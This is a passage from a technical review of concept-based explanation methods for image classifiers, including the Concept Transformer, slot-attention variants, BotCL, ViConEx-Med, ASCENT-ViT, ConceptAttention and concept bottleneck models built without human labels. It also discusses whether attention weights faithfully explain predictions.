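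Rigotti and colleagues also conclude from the proof that relevance and the probability of the preferred class have a strictly positive correlation. This is true if the other relevances stay fixed, but when one relevance changes between photographs, at least one other must change too, because they add up to 1. Suppose the example had a third concept, "black tail", which contributes 1 to Scarlet and 0 to Summer. If 0.2 of the relevance moved from "black wings" to "black tail", Scarlet's score would drop from 2.1 to 1.7, and its probability would drop from 0.77 to 0.69 even though Scarlet is the preferred class of "black tail".

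### Shares are not judgements of presence

A Concept Transformer with softmax over the concepts can't give every concept a low score, as a bottleneck model can, because its attention weights add up to 1 however poor the match. If its only concepts were "red body" and "black wings", it would still divide a total weight of 1 between them for a photograph of a green bird.

The attention weights also shrink when a patch shows more concepts. If a patch matches four concepts equally well, each gets a weight of at most 0.25, so a weight of 0.25 may mean a clear match in one patch and a doubtful one in another.

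Averaging over patches makes a concept's relevance depend on how much of the image it fills. Suppose the wings fill 10 of a photograph's 196 patches and "black wings" gets a weight of 0.9 in each. Those patches add 0.046 to the concept's relevance. In a closer shot of the same bird, where the wings are just as black but fill 40 patches, the same weight per patch adds 0.18.

Setting a relevance to zero therefore differs from showing the model a bird without black wings. In the two-patch example, zeroing the relevance of "black wings" lowered the probability of Scarlet to 0.39. If the network stopped matching "black wings" in both patches, the relevance of "red body" would rise to 1, that of "black wings" would fall to 0, and the probability of Scarlet would be 0.27.

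### Digits, birds and everyday objects

Rigotti and colleagues tested the module on three image datasets. The simplest task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, with the ten digits as concepts. These concepts apply to the whole image, so the module treats the image as a single patch. Attention weights, which are shares of a total, suit this task well because each image contains exactly one digit.

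With 7,000 training images, the model reached 99% accuracy with or without concept supervision. With 100 to 500 images, supervision improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the supervised version also learned from labels that identify the digit, which carry more information than whether it is even or odd. The explanations were easy to follow in the cases shown. For example, the model classified a badly written 8 as odd, and its attention weights were highest for 9 and second highest for 8.

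The bird experiment used CUB with a vision transformer as the encoder. Rigotti and colleagues assigned a concept to a species if at least 45% of the species' photographs had it, then kept the concepts assigned to at least nine species, which left 108. Some concepts describe a part of the bird, and others describe the whole bird, such as its overall shape. They used one module on the patch embeddings for the part concepts and another on the CLS embedding for the whole-bird concepts, then added the two modules' class scores. The total is still a weighted sum, so the class scores remain just as readable.

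The paper's table gives an accuracy of 88.0% (± 0.4) with concept supervision and 76.9% (± 3) without, a difference of 11.1 points. The text gives the gain as 8.2%, and the introduction as 8 to 9%. Neither matches the table, even as a relative gain, which would be about 14%. Supervision improved accuracy considerably by any of these figures.

It is less clear how the module compares with an ordinary classifier, because the table has no vision transformer with a plain linear layer. The version without supervision, which scores 76.9%, isn't a substitute because it still passes everything through attention to a set of unnamed vectors. The other entries are mostly convolutional networks with accuracies between 70.5% and 86.5%, so the module's 88.0% may be due as much to its encoder as to the concepts. Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck model, which scored about 80%, also had an older encoder.

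Rigotti and colleagues analyse a case in which the model misclassified a Scarlet Tanager as a Summer Tanager. The bird's black upper parts were not fully visible, and the "black wings" concept received too little attention. The model attended instead to a concept for a perching-like shape, which they describe as typical of the Summer Tanager. But both tanagers are perching birds, so if this concept favours one of them, that is a result of the labels or the training. The explanation therefore gives information about the model rather than about tanagers.

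They also ran two checks on the connection between the weights and the image. In the first, they started from an empty image and added the original's patches one at a time, beginning with those that gave the highest weight to any concept. The chance of recognising the bird reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when the order was random. The weights therefore carry some information about which patches matter. But patches of bird are more useful than patches of sky, so a heat map that only located the bird would also beat a random order, and the test can't show that the weight on "black wings" picks out wings.

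For the second check, they recoloured a red Cardinal blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", among other changes, and the model classified the bird as an Indigo Bunting. This is better evidence that a concept score follows its concept, since only the colour changed. But it is a single photograph, and the edit wasn't confined to the forehead, so the forehead score may have responded to colour elsewhere on the bird.

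The last dataset, aPY (Attribute Pascal and Yahoo), contains animals, vehicles and household objects in 32 classes, with 64 attributes such as "wheel" and "snout". An object has about 20 of them on average. Rigotti and colleagues trained models with different weights on the explanation loss:

| λ | Concept error | Classification loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 61.2% |
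| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.153 | 60.1% |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.153 | 61.3% |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.160 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.173 | 61.2% |

The concept error fell to about a quarter of its initial value (Rigotti and colleagues call this roughly an order of magnitude), while accuracy barely changed. Learning the concepts therefore didn't bring the accuracy gain seen on the birds. The classification loss rose, so the model assigned somewhat less probability to the correct classes.

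The published concept errors are hard to reconcile with the equations. If the targets are 0 and 1 and about 20 of 64 attributes are present, weights that add up to 1 can give each present attribute only about 0.05, so the mean squared error must be at least 0.28. If the targets also add up to 1, the error is at most 0.03. The published values lie between 0.03 and 0.28, so they fit neither case. Perhaps the module scored each attribute separately on this dataset, or perhaps the error is a sum rather than a mean.

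On some photographs, the model identified visible attributes that annotators had missed, such as the wheels and door of a car. It also misclassified a bottle as a person and assigned it a head, a torso, skin and cloth. Rigotti and colleagues consider this coherent, since an object with a head and a torso should be a person. But the output would be the same if the encoder had first classified the bottle as a person and the attention weights had then reproduced the usual attributes of people, so the coherence doesn't show whether the attributes led to the classification or followed from it.

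### The dispute over attention as explanation

The Concept Transformer was partly a response to a debate that began among text researchers. They studied networks that compute an embedding for each word in its context and use attention to combine these embeddings into one. Researchers commonly highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for the output.

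Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They found that neither held consistently.

For the first, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how much a small change in a word changes the output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged about 0.44. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. Agreement was similarly weak when they measured importance by deleting a word and observing the change in the output.

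For the second, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the network had put much of its weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced practically the same output. Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

The attention weights agreed much better with the gradients when a simpler encoder embedded each word without its context. Agreement was 0.67 to 0.68 on the film reviews and 0.75 to 0.79 on the sports posts. This suggests that context is a large part of the problem. Once every word's embedding contains information from the rest of the review, a high weight on "waste" no longer means that the network relied on that word. A vision transformer's patch embeddings likewise contain information from the rest of the image.

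Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance, regardless of what happens before that layer. They removed the input with the highest weight, rescaled the remaining weights, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The class changed more often than when they removed a random input. But on four datasets, between 84% and 90% of the texts kept their predicted class in both cases, even though the attention layer usually had ten or fewer sentences as inputs.

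Serrano and Smith then removed inputs in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and repeated this in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. In ten of 16 models with contextual encoders, using the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

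Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but rejected their experiment with replaced weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new ones separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Such a search has enormous freedom when a review has 179 words and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that an explanation needn't be the only one possible.

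They also ran experiments in which they forced all attention weights to be equal. The F1 score for telling business news from world news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed little to performance on this task and there was little for the weights to explain. For detecting diabetes in hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also gave the trained attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help this network. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.753 with weights from the original model and 0.503 with weights from a model deliberately trained to attend to different words. On a task about anaemia, however, it scored 0.932 with the deliberately different weights and 0.931 with the original ones, so the original weights don't always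 do better on this test.

### How far the Concept Transformer answers the critics

The design addresses Serrano and Smith's finding that gradients rank importance better than attention weights do. In the Concept Transformer, the gradient of a class score with respect to a concept's relevance is the contribution $\beta_{ci}$, a fixed number that anyone can look up. Because the step is linear, multiplying this number by the relevance gives exactly what the concept added to the score.

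The Concept Transformer doesn't meet Jain and Wallace's demand that different weights give different predictions. On the digit task, moving all the weight from "7" to "9" would leave the answer at "odd". Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply seems right in this case, since "it is a 7" is a good explanation even if a 9 would also have been odd. The explanation loss rules out the alternative by training the module to put the weight on "7" when the image shows a 7.

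The same objection is more serious for heat maps. The module averages over patches, so exchanging the weights of any two patches leaves every relevance, and hence the class, unchanged. In the worked example, patch 1 could have had the weights (0.1, 0.9) and patch 2 (0.8, 0.2), and Scarlet's probability would still be 0.77. If a heat map places "black wings" on a patch, the evidence for that location has to come from the annotations used in training and from whatever information the patch's embedding retains about that patch, because neither the class score nor Proposition 1 supports it.

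Recent work hasn't settled the general dispute, but it takes a more qualified view of attention. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) argue that attention weights don't directly determine the output but contain information that can improve other explanation methods. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, with negative gradients set to zero, and average the products over layers and heads. They then use the result to compute Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a total fairly among contributors. In a deep transformer, this approximates the real model with a simplified one, and they warn that the values reflect the real model only as far as the simplified one does. The Concept Transformer avoids that approximation in its last step, but not in the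 encoder beneath it.

The difficulties in the encoder grow with depth. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, reports that attention weights become more diffuse in deeper layers, making it hard to trace a prediction back to particular inputs. A common remedy is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how information travels through the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, describes rollout as empirically motivated but lacking theoretical justification.

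A stricter standard of faithfulness has also become common. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if removing the components it marks as important reduces performance in proportion, and argues that looking at weights without intervening can't establish what a model uses. Proposition 1 guarantees only that a probability falls, so relevance scores alone don't meet this standard. Relevance scores multiplied by contributions come much closer, because they give the exact change in each class score. The probabilities still don't change in proportion, because softmax is nonlinear.

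Supervising attention may make it more faithful. *CAMAL: Improving Attention Alignment and Faithfulness with Segmentation Masks* (2026) trains a network's attention to match outlined regions of an image, then tests the network by removing and inserting pixels in order of attention. In these tests, the model's confidence followed its attention more closely than with an earlier supervision method or no supervision. The paper also notes that recent work on supervised attention had left out such measurements. Rigotti and colleagues ran an early insertion test, but it ranked each patch by its highest weight on any concept. A test of the name "black wings" would need to remove only the patches with a high weight on that concept and measure how the concept's relevance changes.

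## Other attention designs that compare image patches with concepts

The Concept Transformer stores one vector for each concept, such as "black wings", and compares it with every image patch. The vector for black wings has to match them across different species and lighting conditions, and its meaning comes from labels that record where the wings are in each training image. Later designs change where the concept vectors come from, how much labelling they need, and where in the network patches are compared with concepts. In some of these designs, the attention weights no longer determine the class by themselves.

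### Slots that compete for patches

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, wanted a network to divide a picture into its objects without being told what or where they are. Their method gives the network a few slots, which are lists of numbers that start out random. In each round, every patch divides a total weight of 1 among the slots, much as a patch in the Concept Transformer divides it among the concepts. Each slot then averages the patches' values, using the weights it received, and combines the average with its old content:

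$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{l}\exp(k_i \cdot q_l/\sqrt{D})}, \qquad u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \text{GRU}(s_j, u_j)$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of patch *i*, $q_j$ is the query computed from slot $s_j$, and *D* is the length of the query. The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network with learned gates that control how much of the old slot is kept.

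Take three patches and two slots:

| Patch | Share for slot 1 | Share for slot 2 | Weight in slot 1's average | Weight in slot 2's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Slot 1 now consists mostly of wing, so its next query will usually match the wing patch even better. Locatello and colleagues ran three rounds of this procedure, which they compare to k-means clustering. K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. On rendered scenes of simple objects, the slots' grouping of pixels scored 98.8 on an index where 100 means perfect agreement with the true objects and 0 means chance-level agreement.

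The slots are interchangeable by design. If two slots swap their starting values, they also swap their results, so a slot that holds the wing in one photograph may hold the branch in the next. This is fine for finding objects, but matching slots to concepts requires a slot that means "black wings" in every photograph.

### Concept-Centric Transformers

Hong and colleagues doubted that one stored vector could capture which image features matter for a concept, because the same position in three photographs of a Winter Wren may be informative in one and useless in another. Their Concept-Centric Transformer runs slot attention first, with one slot per concept, and uses the filled slots in place of the stored vectors. To keep each slot tied to the same concept, they add a vector to it that encodes its number. The rest works like the Concept Transformer. (In the paper's notation, the softmax that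 compares patches with concepts runs over the patches. Every relevance would then be the same, so it presumably runs over the concepts.)

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{expl}}\lVert A - H\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\,\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i} -a_i \log a_i$$

The first two losses are the classification loss and the explanation loss of the Concept Transformer. The third is a sparsity loss that averages $-a\log a$ over all attention weights $a$. With two concepts, the sparsity loss is 0.35 for a patch that divides its attention equally and 0.16 for one that divides it 0.9 to 0.1. This loss pushes each patch towards a single concept but doesn't affect which one, so only the explanation loss can link a slot to a named concept. Setting the weight of the explanation loss, $\lambda_{\text{expl}}$, to zero gives a version that needs no concept labels.

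Hong and colleagues call the Concept-Centric Transformer's explanations faithful by design because the model satisfies Rigotti and colleagues' Proposition 1, but it does so only for one photograph at a time. In the Concept Transformer, a unit of relevance for "black wings" adds the same amount to the Scarlet Tanager score in every image. In the Concept-Centric Transformer, this amount depends on the slot, which contains features of the photograph, so the image affects the score through the slot as well as through the relevance. Suppose "black wings" has a relevance of 0.55 in two photographs, but a unit of relevance adds 3 to the Scarlet Tanager score in one and 0.5 in the other. The concept's contributions to the score then differ by about 1.4, and nobody could tell this from the relevances.

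The model was accurate on all three datasets that Hong and colleagues used:

| Test | Plain encoder | Concept Transformer | Concept-Centric Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, class | 86.2% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, concept | – | 73.3% | 83.4% |
| CUB, with concept labels | – | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| CUB, without concept labels | – | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| ImageNet, first 200 classes | 83.3% | 27.0% | 83.7% |

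CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 kinds of things in 20 groups. Hong and colleagues treated the kinds as concepts and the groups as classes, so "boy" is a concept and "people" is a class. The ten-point gain in concept accuracy is the best evidence for their design. In one example, both models recognised a person, but the Concept Transformer gave the highest weight to "baby", while the Concept-Centric Transformer gave it to "boy", the correct concept. The comparison with the plain encoder is less informative because that model predicts only the groups and doesn't benefit from the finer labels.

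On CUB, the best Concept-Centric Transformer reached 91.2% accuracy using a large Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows. The comparison doesn't include a plain Swin classifier, so it's hard to say how much of that accuracy comes from the slots. Removing the concept labels barely lowered the model's accuracy, whereas the Concept Transformer lost 11 points without them. The second route may be one reason for this difference.

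The concepts it finds without labels don't always match a property that has a name. After training, Hong and colleagues looked at heat maps and described one concept as focusing on the beak and upper torso, another as covering the beak, eyes and tail, and a third as separating the bird from a complex background.

The ImageNet test used 50 concepts and no concept labels. The original slot attention reached only 76.3%. The best result came from BO-QSA, a variant from *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022). Hong and colleagues tried it because random starting slots make it harder to bind a slot to an object. Another model did well with 50 scores, so having too few scores to separate 200 classes does not by itself explain the Concept Transformer's 27.0%.

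### BotCL and concepts found through the class labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced BotCL, the Bottleneck Concept Learner, in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. They wanted to avoid the cost of labelling concepts by hand, and they noted that concepts chosen by people may not be useful to a network. BotCL learns its concepts and its classifier together, whereas most methods at the time discovered concepts separately from training on the task.

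It borrows the matching of slots and patches but keeps one learned vector per concept for all images. The attention weights for concept κ can all be close to zero when the concept is absent, unlike shares of a fixed total. BotCL adds them up over the image positions *m* and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$t_\kappa = \tanh\Big(\sum_m a_{\kappa m}\Big)$$

A sum of 0.1 gives a score of 0.10, a sum of 3 gives 0.995, and a sum of 12 gives practically 1. A bird photographed up close therefore gets almost the same score for its wings as a distant one, even if its wings fill four times as many patches. In the Concept Transformer, the relevance of the wings would grow with the area they fill. A single linear layer computes the class from these scores alone.

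BotCL is trained without concept labels, so it relies on other losses to make the concept scores useful. The main one is a contrastive loss, which rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, then pushes the dot product of two photographs' scores up if the photographs belong to the same class and down if they don't. Two more losses push the image features behind a concept to be similar across photographs and to differ from those of other concepts. A last one pushes each score towards 0 or 1.

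The contrastive loss uses class labels, so it pushes together the concept scores of birds of the same species even when they look different, such as a yellowish female Scarlet Tanager and a red male. CUB's species-level labels have much the same effect.

With 50 concepts and a ResNet-18 encoder, BotCL classified 74.0% of the CUB photographs correctly, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same type of encoder. On the first 200 classes of ImageNet, the figures were 79.5% and 78.6%, and a larger ResNet brought BotCL to 83.0%. With more than 200 classes, BotCL's accuracy fell below the linear classifier's. However, good accuracy with 50 concepts doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, because even eight yes-or-no scores have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 classes its own code.

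Wang and colleagues investigated what BotCL's concepts mean by switching them off. For handwritten digits, they trained BotCL to reconstruct each image from its concept scores. One concept responded to the lower part of the vertical stroke in a 9, and with its score set to zero, the reconstruction looked like a 0. On CUB, one concept responded to the yellow head of a blackbird, and switching it off brought more black-headed birds into the list of most similar photographs. Switching off a concept that responded to feet left the list unchanged. These examples suggest that some scores correspond to visible parts, but a person still has to look at the photographs and name the concepts.

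### Concept tokens inside the transformer

Several colours in a skin lesion can be a sign of melanoma, and a doctor may want to see where a model found each one. Outlining every colour in thousands of images is slow, so *ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) presents a model that maps where each colour appears but needs only image-level labels, such as "blue-gray: present", for training.

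ViConEx-Med has a visual token for every concept instead of a single CLS token. In its first layers, the patches attend only to each other. Later layers add the concept tokens, which gather information from the patches. The full version also has a text token for every concept, which starts from a description that ChatGPT wrote and a medical image-text model encoded. The text tokens attend to the patches first, followed by the visual tokens.

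The model scores each concept in three ways. It averages the numbers in the visual token, does the same for the text token, and takes the highest value in a map computed from the patches. It then averages the three scores and converts the result to a probability. Training compares each score with the image-level label separately:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{visual}} + \beta L_{\text{patch}} + \gamma L_{\text{text}} + \delta L_{\text{separation}}$$

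The separation loss pushes the visual tokens to differ from one another, so that "red" and "black" don't attend to the same places.

To locate a concept, the model adds the attention maps of the concept's two tokens, multiplies the sum by the patch map, and smooths the result using the attention between patches. The resulting map is related to the concept score but doesn't determine it, because the score depends on what the tokens contain after several layers, and the attention weights show only part of how that content was computed.

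Patrício and colleagues tested the model on five sets of medical images and on SynSkin, a set of 10,015 artificial lesions they generated with known colour regions. They compared each map with the true region using the Dice score, which is twice the area the two share divided by the sum of their areas.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, visual tokens only | Concept accuracy, full model | Dice, visual tokens only | Dice, full model |
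| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 86.3% | 85.2% | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| Derm7pt (skin) | 86.1% | 85.3% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| PH² (skin) | 88.4% | 84.9% | 75.0% | 77.2% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin) | 88.1% | 88.2% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| DDR (retina) | 72.6% | 70.3% | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| SynSkin (artificial) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 63.6% | 65.1% |

Adding text improved the maps on five of the six datasets but lowered concept accuracy on five. The differences are mostly small, and the PH² test set has only 21 images. An ordinary vision transformer trained to predict the same concepts reached 87.2% accuracy on HAM10000, so producing the maps reduced accuracy there by at most a couple of points.

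A model can predict concepts almost perfectly but locate them only moderately well, even on clean artificial images. On SynSkin, the model almost always identified the colours in a lesion, but its maps had only 65% overlap with the true regions.

ViConEx-Med predicts concepts but not a diagnosis, because Patrício and colleagues propose it as a triage tool for clinicians. The concepts therefore have no class prediction to explain.

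### Several scales and positions

A vision transformer cuts every image into patches of the same size. A beak may fill part of a patch in one photograph and nine patches in another, and the Concept Transformer does nothing to relate the two. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) considered the Concept Transformer fragile to small changes in scale, and their *ASCENT-ViT* adds information about scale before comparing patches with concepts.

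A small convolutional network processes the image at three resolutions. Each patch embedding from the vision transformer then gathers features from a few learned sampling points at each resolution, and the model adds the result to the embedding:

$$z = \text{norm}\big(z_q + \psi \cdot I \cdot \text{MSDA}(z_q, p_q, c)\big)$$

Here $z_q$ is the original patch embedding, $p_q$ is its reference position in the image, *c* is the features at the three resolutions, and MSDA (multi-scale deformable attention) is the operation that samples them. The learned vector *I* and the chosen number ψ control how much the sampled features contribute. The concept part that follows resembles the Concept Transformer and uses the same kind of loss on the distance between attention weights and annotated locations. For ten concepts on AWA2, the animal dataset, Sinha and colleagues got these locations from a segmentation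 model, Segment Anything 2, instead of from people.

They also ran a comparison missing from Rigotti and colleagues' paper. On CUB, a ViT-Base classifier without concepts scored 82.9%. Adding the Concept Transformer's module raised this to 84.4%, and the full ASCENT-ViT reached 85.7%. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest the concept module improves accuracy by a point or two with the same encoder, much less than the gap between supervised and unsupervised versions of the Concept Transformer.

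With the larger ViT-Large, ASCENT-ViT scored 87.3% on CUB, compared with 86.3% for the Concept Transformer's module and 81.0% for a concept bottleneck model. On AWA2, it scored nearly the same as the Concept Transformer's module (63.7% against 63.6%). A Swin encoder, which already handles scale better, gained almost nothing on CUB (85.74% against 85.71%). This fits Sinha and colleagues' explanation that the improvement comes from handling scale better.

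The concept maps improved more. The share of annotated concept pixels that the model found rose from 83.6% to 87.2% on CUB and from 68.0% to 73.1% on AWA2. This measure does not count false positives, so a map that covered the whole image would score 100%, and part of the gain could come from larger maps. On kidney scans, where Sinha and colleagues also counted background pixels, accuracy rose from 94.3% to 95.8%, but the standard deviation across runs was about 2 points.

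### ConceptAttention and image generators

A related problem in image generation is finding which part of a picture corresponds to a word such as "dragon". *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Flux, a diffusion transformer, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image matching a text prompt. Flux's layers process image patches and prompt words together, and the attention weights between them give a rough map of where each word applies. But these maps exist only for words in the prompt, and adding a word changes the picture.

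ConceptAttention gets around this by sending extra concept words supplied by the user, such as "dragon" and "sky", through the same layers. Each layer processes them with the weights it already has for prompt words, so no further training is needed. The concepts attend to the patches and to each other, but the patches and the prompt never attend to the concepts, so adding them doesn't change the image.

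At each layer, the method takes the attention output of every patch, $o_x$, and of every concept, $o_c$, and compares them:

$$\text{map} = \text{softmax}(o_x\, o_c^\top)$$

The softmax divides each patch among the concepts. The method averages the maps over the last ten of the 18 layers that keep text and image separate.

Helbling and colleagues tested several versions on photographs with known outlines. They added noise to each photograph and then passed it through Flux. Their main measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU). As in network dissection, it divides shared area by total area, and the result is then averaged over the regions or classes tested. Raw attention weights between queries and keys scored 59.9%, and attention outputs scored 71.0%.

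The likely reason is that the layer computes the query for "dragon" before it has matched the word to this particular picture. The output comes afterwards, so it contains features of the patches that the word attended to, and a dot product with the patches' outputs can find similar patches. Two further results support this explanation. Comparing the values before any mixing gave only 29.7%, so the mixing matters. When the concepts attended to the patches but not to each other, the score was 62.0%. Helbling and colleagues suspect that attention among the concepts pushes their embeddings apart, which would reduce overlap between concepts such as "dragon" and "sky".

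On this dataset, ImageNet-Segmentation, ConceptAttention labelled 83.1% of pixels correctly. It scored 71.0% mIoU, slightly above the 69.4% of the best competing method, which used attention maps from the vision transformer DINO. Its lead was larger on PascalVOC photographs with several classes, where it scored 51.4% mIoU, compared with 38.1% for a method based on CLIP and 27.0% for Flux's raw attention weights.

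ConceptAttention locates concepts in an image rather than classifying the image. In the single-object tests, Helbling and colleagues supplied the name of the object in the photograph and a fixed set of background words. The tests therefore measured whether the method could find the object, not whether it could determine that the object was present. Each patch's scores across the supplied words sum to 1, so the method would still produce a map if the right word were missing from the list.

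### How the designs compare

The table compares the designs by who supplies the concepts, what links each concept to its name, and whether the predicted class depends only on the attention scores.

| Design | Who supplies the concepts | What fixes their names | Does the class depend on attention scores alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Transformer | People | Concept labels, with locations for parts | Yes |
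| Concept-Centric Transformer, with concept labels | People | Concept labels, with locations for parts | No, also on the contents of the slots |
| Concept-Centric Transformer, without concept labels | Training | Nothing; people name them afterwards | No, also on the contents of the slots |
| BotCL | Training, guided by class labels | Nothing; people name them afterwards | Yes |
| ViConEx-Med | People | Image-level concept labels | It predicts no class |
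| ASCENT-ViT | People | Concept labels, with locations from people or a segmentation model | Yes |
| ConceptAttention | The user, as words | The generator's training on images with text | It predicts no class |

For the Concept Transformer and ASCENT-ViT, "yes" applies to the weights of all attention heads taken separately, not to their average.

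## Getting concepts without human labels

Most of the designs described so far need concept labels, which few datasets have. Several groups have therefore built concept layers without asking people to label images. They all assume that a large pretrained model already contains the concepts, so developers only need to extract them.

Some methods for getting concepts without human labels start with words. A language model lists concepts for each class, a vision-language model scores every image against each concept, and a linear layer predicts the class from the scores. Other methods start with the features of a trained network, look for directions in them that recur across many images, and then name those directions.

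The shared premise isn't obviously true. Linear probes that Koh and colleagues trained on a standard network recovered the knee concepts less accurately than their bottleneck model did. But that network was trained on X-rays only to predict the grade, whereas a model trained on captioned images also has to distinguish colours, parts and materials, because captions mention them.

### Scoring a photograph against a phrase

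The usual vision-language model in this work is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training on captioned images from the web raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it for mismatched pairs.

Suppose a photograph of a Scarlet Tanager has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), the phrase "black wings" has (0.8, 0.6, 0), and "green body" has (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the photograph's cosine similarity to each phrase is their dot product, which is 0.96 for "black wings" and 0.48 for "green body". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and their similarities lie much closer together.

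Anyone can add a concept to such a system by typing its name. But the score measures how well a photograph matches a phrase, which is not quite the same as whether the concept is visible. A photograph of a tanager with its wings hidden behind a leaf might still match "black wings" if captions for similar photographs often mention them.

### Post-hoc CBM

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn a trained classifier into a concept bottleneck model without retraining its encoder. They represent each concept by a vector in the encoder's embedding space. If labelled examples exist, even in another dataset, the vector is a concept activation vector, as in TCAV. They used 50 pairs of images for each concept. Without labelled examples, if the encoder is CLIP's, the vector is the text embedding of the concept's name.

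The score of concept *i* is the projection of the image embedding $f(x)$ onto the concept's vector $c_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

The concept names came from ConceptNet, a public collection of facts such as "a cat has whiskers", not from a language model. For each class, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took every term that ConceptNet links to it through one of five relations, including parts, properties and materials. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 527 for CIFAR-100.

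The final predictor is a linear layer with an elastic-net penalty on its weights *w*:

$$\Omega = \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

The first term adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the second adds up their squares. A weight of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the first term but only 0.0001 to the second. Removing a small weight therefore barely lowers the second term, while the first term pushes many weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer weights and a shorter explanation.

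With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, an ordinary linear classifier scored 70.1% on CIFAR-100. The bottleneck scored 52.0% with 170 concepts learned from labelled images and 60.0% with the 527 text concepts. The text concepts scored higher without labelled images, but there were also three times as many of them.

CLIP was less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues used labelled images for skin lesions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one. With eight concepts, the bottleneck reached 0.947 on HAM10000, close to the original network's 0.963. They also claim a match on a second skin dataset, ISIC, but the bottleneck scored considerably lower there, at 0.736 compared with 0.821. They also tried adding a direct connection from the embedding to the class, which a later section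 discusses.

### Label-free CBM

Post-hoc CBM can use text concepts only with CLIP's own encoder, because other encoders' embeddings aren't comparable with text embeddings. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues removed this restriction in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) by using CLIP's scores as training targets for a concept layer on top of any encoder.

They got the concepts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. For each class, they asked it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The second request deliberately brings in context. A concept set for tanagers might include "leaves", which could help accuracy but would make the background a legitimate part of the explanation. (For CUB, they used only the first request.)

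Oikarinen and colleagues then removed several kinds of concepts:

- those longer than 30 characters
- those with a similarity above 0.85 to a class name, since "Scarlet Tanager" would be a useless explanation for Scarlet Tanager
- those with a similarity above 0.9 to a concept already on the list
- those that match even their five best training images poorly, according to CLIP
- those that the new concept layer can't reproduce after training.

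To train the concept layer, they compute CLIP's score for every training image and every concept. The layer is a linear map from the encoder's features. For concept *i*, let $q_i$ be the list of the layer's outputs over all training images and $P_i$ the list of CLIP's scores, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

$$\text{sim}_i = \frac{q_i^3 \cdot P_i^3}{\lVert q_i^3\rVert\,\lVert P_i^3\rVert}$$

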